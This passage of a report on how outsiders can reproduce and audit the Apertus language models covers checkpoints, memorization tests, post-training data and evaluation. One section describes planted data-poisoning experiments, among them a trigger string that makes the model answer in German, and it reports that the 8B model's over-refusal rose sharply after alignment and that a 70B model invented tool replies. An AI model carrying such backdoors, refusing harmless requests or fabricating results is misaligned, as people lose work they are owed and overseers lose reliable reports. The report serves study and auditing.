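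Without the optimizer state, AdEMAMix would have to rebuild its slow average of past gradients. An outsider could still continue training from a checkpoint, but would get a different model than the original run produced.

The team itself used checkpoints to choose the data for later stages. It took partly trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained each on a different candidate mixture for another 100 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, and compared the results. Outsiders could use the public checkpoints for similar experiments, or to study why the 70B model hardly changed when the learning rate fell at the end of training. Models usually improve noticeably at that stage, as the 8B did. The team suspects that the 70B's peak learning rate was too low.

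### Matching a checkpoint to its data

To find out what a checkpoint had trained on, an outsider has to convert its step number into tokens. The report gives the exact step at which each stage began, with the tokens used by then:

| Stage | 70B: first step | 70B: tokens so far | 8B: first step | 8B: tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 569,655 | 5.165 trillion | Not used | Not used |
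| 3 | 789,001 | 8.845 trillion | 1,678,000 | 7.038 trillion |
| 4 | 989,501 | 12.209 trillion | 2,269,525 | 12.000 trillion |
| 5 | 1,062,328 | 13.431 trillion | 2,429,920 | 13.345 trillion |

A 70B checkpoint from step 1,000,000 comes 10,499 steps after the start of Stage 4. Those steps used 16.78 million tokens each, or 0.176 trillion in total, bringing the model to about 12.4 trillion training tokens. The exact figures matter near a stage boundary. The report's rounded figures put the start of Stage 4 at 12 trillion tokens, but the 70B model was still in Stage 3 at 12.1 trillion.

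The same arithmetic exposes an error in the report. Its section on batch size says that the 8B model's batch doubled after 8 trillion tokens, but the caption to its data table puts the doubling at 7 trillion, with the switch to Stage 3. The report also gives the total as 2.6 million steps, which makes it possible to test both versions:

| Doubling at | Steps before | Steps after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
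| 7 trillion tokens | 1.67 million | 0.95 million | 2.62 million |
| 8 trillion tokens | 1.91 million | 0.83 million | 2.74 million |

The total fits the batch size doubling at 7 trillion tokens better than at 8 trillion, and the stage boundaries confirm this. At the smaller batch size, 1,678,000 steps use exactly the 7.038 trillion tokens listed for the start of Stage 3. The steps from there to the start of Stage 4 bring the count to the listed 12 trillion only at the larger batch size. If the batch size had doubled at 8 trillion, the model would have reached only 11 trillion by that point.

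The peer-reviewed version by Hernández-Cano and colleagues still gives 8 trillion tokens as the point where the batch size doubled, alongside a count of 2.6 million steps. The mistaken 8 trillion figure may come from the FP8 experiment, which did begin at about 8 trillion tokens. Anyone rerunning the 8B model should check the launch scripts and public logs, then double the batch size at the start of Stage 3.

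### Testing for memorization

To measure how well the Goldfish loss worked, the team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. One set went into Stages 1 and 2 and another into Stage 3. After training, the team gave the base models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they produced with the original text.

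The main measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the original that the output reproduces in the right order, even with other words in between. The table shows some of the 70B results for 500-token beginnings. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable next token, and "sampled" means it chose at random among likely ones.

| Times inserted | Rouge-L, greedy | Rouge-L, sampled | Longest exact match, greedy |
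|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 1.0% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 1.3% |

Even after 128 repetitions of a passage, the model recalled hardly more of it than of passages it had never seen. The sampled results are stronger evidence of this than the greedy ones, because under greedy decoding the model often fell into repetitive loops, which lower the score whether or not it has memorized the text.

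The team did not train a second 70B model without the Goldfish loss, so the evidence that this loss limits recall of training text comes from smaller models. The team trained Llama-style models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, with and without the loss. The loss kept recall low at all three sizes, although the 8B model still recalled slightly more of the passages it had seen most often.

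The Apertus models memorized some famous texts. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works appear on many websites, often with different line breaks. One extra line break changes the 50-token window, so the program masks different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens masked in another.

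Schlag lists "no memorisation" among Apertus's features, which is too strong given these cases. The same weakness could affect copyrighted text that many sites reprint in different layouts, such as news agency reports or song lyrics. Outsiders can investigate this without training a model, because the team published both the weights and the Gutenberg passages.

### Planted errors and secrets

The team also added a small amount of artificial data to study data poisoning, in which someone slips text into the training data to change a model's behaviour. Some documents contain false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. Others are conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a special string of characters, and the assistant replies in German. There are 50 of these conversations, each included twice.

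Other planted texts, which test memorization in harder cases, include random token sequences, invented personal details, and sequences with varied beginnings designed to get around the Goldfish loss. The team also added documents about 100 fictional events and repeated some up to 1,000 times to see whether a model learns facts without memorizing the wording.

All this data is public, so an outsider can give the special string to a finished model and see whether it answers in German. Running the same test on successive checkpoints would show when the behavior appeared and whether it faded after Stage 2, the last stage to contain the poisoned data.

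## Post-training materials and evaluation tools

The team turned the version 1 base models into instruct models in two steps, supervised fine-tuning and QRPO. Outsiders could repeat both with far less compute than pretraining. One pass through the fine-tuning data would come to about 17 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the pretraining total, even if every example filled the 4,096-token limit.

| Step in version 1 | What the team published | What its release list lacks |
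|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mixture of conversations, preparation and training code | The mixture, although it is on Hugging Face |
| QRPO on ordinary prompts | Method, settings and training code | Generated answers and their rewards |
| QRPO on controversial prompts | Swiss AI Charter and judge prompts | Generated answers and the judge's scores |
| Chatbot set-up | Conversation format and system prompt | – |

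Swiss AI's *Post-Training Data Processing Pipeline* describes eight stages that the posttraining-data repository uses to prepare the conversations. The first four download a dataset, convert it to a common chat format, remove samples with licensing restrictions and remove samples that overlap with benchmarks. Because the stages are self-contained, an auditor can run a single filter on a single dataset.

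Swiss AI's posttraining repository, the *SwissAI Post-Training Codebase*, lists scripts for repeating the fine-tuning and alignment experiments, along with configuration files for datasets, models and DeepSpeed, a program that spreads training over several GPUs.

### The licence filter and its cost

Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain in the peer-reviewed version of their report that the team accepted a dataset only if its licence allowed redistribution and commercial use and its makers had documented how they collected it. The team also compared the overall licence of each mixture of datasets with the licences of its parts, and rejected mixtures whose makers had relicensed a part without the right to do so.

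Anyone auditing this filter could start with the 883,513 questions and answers from Wikipedia, the second-largest source in the mixture. Wikipedia's own text has a share-alike licence, which the team's rules exclude.

To measure how much the filters hurt performance, the team took an 8B checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining and fine-tuned it on different versions of Tulu 3, an existing data mixture. Removing benchmark overlaps made almost no difference. The table shows the results of also applying the licence filter.

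| Test | Without licence filter | With licence filter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), with reasoning | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| MMLU, with reasoning, strict scoring | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.486 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.353 | 0.384 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.443 | 0.417 |
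| Mean of all 13 tests | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| Mean without the two MMLU scores | 0.455 | 0.456 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report the BBQ scores as the average, which they say fell from 0.443 to 0.417. The last two rows above are recalculated from the 13 columns of their table. The true average fell by 6.7%, slightly more than their 5.8%, and the entire drop came from MMLU. Their averages for six multilingual tests, 0.511 and 0.489, also don't match their table, where the columns average 0.474 and 0.456.

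The licence filter therefore had a narrower effect than the team's summary suggests. Part of the MMLU drop may also be due to the form of the answers rather than lost knowledge, since the score fell much further under strict scoring. The finished 8B instruct model, which the team trained on a different mixture, scored 60.9% on MMLU with reasoning.

### How the team removed benchmark questions

If a model trains on the questions in a benchmark, its score on that benchmark no longer measures ability. The team searched each training prompt for any run of eight tokens that also occurs in a benchmark prompt. When it found one, it added up all the overlaps of at least five tokens between the two prompts and removed the training sample if the total was more than half the benchmark prompt's length.

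Suppose a benchmark prompt has 60 tokens and shares stretches of 20, 12 and 4 tokens with a training prompt. The 4-token stretch doesn't count, which leaves 32 shared tokens, or 53% of the benchmark prompt, so the training sample is removed.

The rule also caught hundreds of translated problems. In one case, a benchmark problem in Urdu and a training sample in English both involved simplifying the same fraction, and the formula alone gave an overlap of 62%. A translated history question has no formula to match, so the rule would probably miss it.

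### How many fine-tuning examples?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give more than one size for the fine-tuning mixture, and none matches the size of the dataset that Swiss AI published as apertus-sft-mixture.

| Where the figure comes from | Examples |
|---|---|
| Total in the report's text | About 3.8 million |
| Sum of the six categories in the report's text | About 4.57 million |
| Total in the report's table | 4,184,087 |
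| Published dataset | 3.94 million |

The table's rows add up to its total, but the text and the table differ on individual categories. For mathematics and reasoning, the text gives 771,000 examples and the table gives 485,526. The team revised the mixture eight times, so the figures may describe different drafts. The data section of the peer-reviewed version gives no total, but it repeats the sizes of the two largest multilingual sources, and these match the table.

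The published dataset has about 240,000 (6%) fewer examples than the table lists. Swiss AI last updated it on 19 September 2025, 17 days after the models came out, so it may differ from the data used in training. The difference probably matters little for an approximate reproduction, but an outsider attempting an exact one would first have to establish which version the team used, by comparing the number of examples from each source and checking the configuration files.

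### Preference training with QRPO

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) trains a model on scored answers. Many developers instead use DPO, which compares answers in pairs and ignores how good each one is. QRPO replaces each raw score with a percentile, calculated against ten reference answers that the fine-tuned Apertus model generates for each prompt. An answer that scores at least as high as eight of them has a quantile reward of 0.8.

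The training then minimizes this loss, averaged over prompts x and answers y:

L = (R(x, y) − β · log Z − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])²

R is the quantile reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before QRPO. The loss reaches zero when π equals π₀ · exp(R/β) / Z, so answers with a high percentile become more probable. A larger β keeps the model closer to the fine-tuned model.

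Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Other methods have to estimate or avoid it, but QRPO can use the exact value, Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1), because percentiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The team set β to 5 and divided it by the length of each answer. In the team's trials, QRPO and DPO did about equally well on the 8B model, and QRPO did better on the 70B model.

The prompts came from the preference data for OLMo 2, minus parts with unsuitable licences. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sorted them into ordinary and controversial prompts. The ordinary set has 380,537 prompts and the controversial set has 72,698, including some the team added from two other datasets. The model's labels agreed with those of human volunteers 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts, so the boundary between ordinary and controversial is partly a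 matter of opinion.

### The Swiss AI Charter and its judge

For controversial prompts, the team scored answers against the Swiss AI Charter, whose 11 articles cover subjects such as preventing harm, respectful communication and human agency. The tenth article requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans".

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side on an article agreed that chatbots should follow it. When neutral answers are included, about 91% agreed. Few people would object to accurate answers or courtesy, so the survey is more informative about the principles than about how a model should apply them when they conflict.

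Qwen3-32B also served as the judge. The team gave it the whole charter, a question and an answer, and had it return only a rating from 1 to 9. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, so a 60% probability of 7 and a 40% probability of 8 gives a score of 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs.

To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Qwen3-32B was also the judge, so the test probably makes it look more reliable than it is. The charter and the prompts are public, so an outsider could run a fairer test with human ratings. In the slides, Schlag credits the judging to "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models", but the technical report names only Qwen3-32B.

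The recommended system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, contains a summary of the charter. Version 1's default prompt also includes the current date, so a comparison of answers from different days should use the same date in every prompt.

### Where openness depends on other models

Five outside models generated answers for QRPO. Three were Alibaba's: the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 and the 72B version of Qwen 2.5. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) and Llama 3.3 (70B). Hernández-Cano and colleagues class the Llama and Qwen models they compare as open-weight, meaning outsiders can't inspect the models' training data.

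Rewards for ordinary prompts came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model fine-tuned on 26 million preference pairs. Its developers started from Llama 3.1, so even full access to the pairs would not reveal everything that shaped its scores. An auditor can read every article of the charter but can't trace why Qwen3-32B rates one answer as more faithful to it than another.

The missing answers and scores are a more practical obstacle. For each ordinary prompt, the outside models generated 11 answers and Apertus generated 10, about 8 million in total. For training, the team chose one answer per prompt that scored above all of Apertus's own and one from the bottom end of the range. It sampled the answers with some randomness, so an outsider who repeats the process will get different text and different pairs.

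The release list doesn't include a dataset of these answers or scores. One may still be public, since the list also omits the fine-tuning mixture, which is public. Without such a dataset, outsiders can reproduce the QRPO stage only approximately. Saved answers and scores would let them replay it without running any of the six outside models.

### What version 1.5 adds

For version 1.5 the team did publish much of this intermediate data. The Swiss AI Initiative's Hugging Face page lists these datasets:

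| Dataset | Rows | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5-SFT-mix | 3.8 million | Fine-tuning conversations |
| Apertus-v1.5-Preference-Pool | 258,000 | Prompts with scored answers |
| Apertus-v1.5-Preference-Data | 246,000 | Pairs of better and worse answers |
| if-rl-singleturn-prompts | 79,600 | Instruction-following prompts for reinforcement learning |
| if-rl-singleturn-hard-prompts | 61,400 | Harder prompts of the same kind |

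To build the preference data, Xu and colleagues had 24 models write answers and Qwen3-235B score them, then paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. They trained the 70B model on these pairs. Because the pairs are fixed, an outsider can repeat this stage from the published RLVR model without generating any new data.

The 8B model was trained with online DPO without first using the fixed pairs. In online DPO, the model generates new answers during training and a judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, ranks them. The 70B model also went through this stage, after training on the fixed pairs. Repeating it requires generating new answers, 12 per prompt for the 8B, but the compute required is modest. The 8B run took under 12 hours on 24 four-GPU nodes, or at most about 1,150 GPU hours.

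The last stage for the 8B model, charter alignment with SDPO, took only two hours on 128 GPUs. A Qwen judge wrote comments on how an answer could follow the charter better, and the model learned to answer as if it had already read them. The team also tried letting Apertus criticize its own answers, which would remove one outside model from the process. This aligned the model better with the charter but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team kept the Qwen judge.

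Version 1.5 still depends on outside models at other points, and on more of them than version 1 did. Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote some of the worked reasoning in the fine-tuning data. Unlike version 1, the finished models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found no other provider's identity in the post-training data, but they suspect that Apertus picked up the trait from text written by other models. Outsiders can search the published mixture for the cause, though research the team cites suggests that such traits can pass between models without any visible trace in the text.

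The SFT mix has 3.8 million rows, about 90,000 more than the 3,707,851 text examples in the technical report. It is too small to contain the image data, which came to 43.9 million sequences for the 8B model, so outsiders have to assemble that data from the original sources.

The published SFT, RLVR and DPO models are useful for tracing a behaviour to the training stage where it arose. On OR-Bench, a set of requests that are meant to be harmless but resemble harmful ones, the 8B model refused 3.6% after fine-tuning and 81.5% after alignment, and most of the increase came from DPO. Some of the prompts should be refused, so the final rate overstates how often the model refuses harmless requests. Anyone can check where the change occurred by running the same prompts through the three models.

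### The evaluation suite

The team ran its tests with a modified copy of lm-evaluation-harness, a program by the research group EleutherAI that gives models standard questions and scores the answers. The version 1 suite covers 94 languages and includes tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, safety and culture. The team wrote SwitzerlandQA, which tests Swiss regional knowledge in five languages.

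The technical report lists the settings for each post-training test: its name in the program, the scoring method, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the model reasons before answering. Neither version's release list includes the models' raw answers, so an outsider who gets a different score can't compare individual answers to find out why.

Scoring choices can change results far more than a new training run. Xu and colleagues tested the version 1 base models again for their own report, which allows a comparison with the original scores:

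| Test | Apertus 8B, 2025 | Apertus 8B, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 59.8 | 78.8 | 60.0 | 79.3 |
| CulturalBench | 55.2 | 69.7 | 43.1 | 67.2 |
| PIQA | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| XCOPA | 66.5 | 65.6 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| XNLI | 45.2 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 |

The two reports' scores agree to within about a point on three of the tests. HellaSwag scores rose by 19 points for both models. Since the models' weights had not changed, the increase must come from the scoring. The 2026 scores are probably adjusted for the length of each answer option, as in the version 1 report's post-training tests. Scores from the two reports are therefore not interchangeable, even for tests with the same name.

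Some tests also need a judge model. For RealToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic output, Xu and colleagues name Llama-Guard-4 in one place and LLaMA-Guard3 in another. An outsider would have to check the code to see which model was used before repeating the test.

### Outside tests and reuse

Schlag's slides cite an evaluation of Apertus 8B by Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre and the chip company Cerebras. They also cite results from a paper by Chang and colleagues on Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning in over 100 languages. Version 1's technical report doesn't include Global PIQA, so those results can't confirm the report's scores.

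Outsiders who want to confirm the published scores will need to run the model themselves. Most of the team's benchmarks depend on the probability the model gives each possible answer, and several companies that host Apertus don't provide these probabilities.

Independent testers have found other kinds of faults. Fifteen organizations tested the weights before the release of version 1.5. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the 70B model sometimes requested information from an external tool and then invented the reply. OnPrem.ai traced the fault to a configuration file, and the team corrected it.

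Adapting a finished model takes much less hardware than repeating its training. Swiss AI's *Apertus Fine-Tuning Recipes* states that a single 40 GB GPU is enough to fine-tune the 8B model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton of Ticino has installed an Apertus-based translation tool in its own computer centre so that confidential documents stay there.

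Other users have trained the model further. The developers of *Apertus-no-feedback* fine-tuned all the weights of the 8B base model with LLaMA-Factory, a general training program unconnected with Swiss AI. They left the data description in their model card blank, so nobody else can repeat their work from the card. Both Apertus-no-feedback and the Ticino tool rely on the published weights, which an open-weight model would also have supplied. *One year on has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026.
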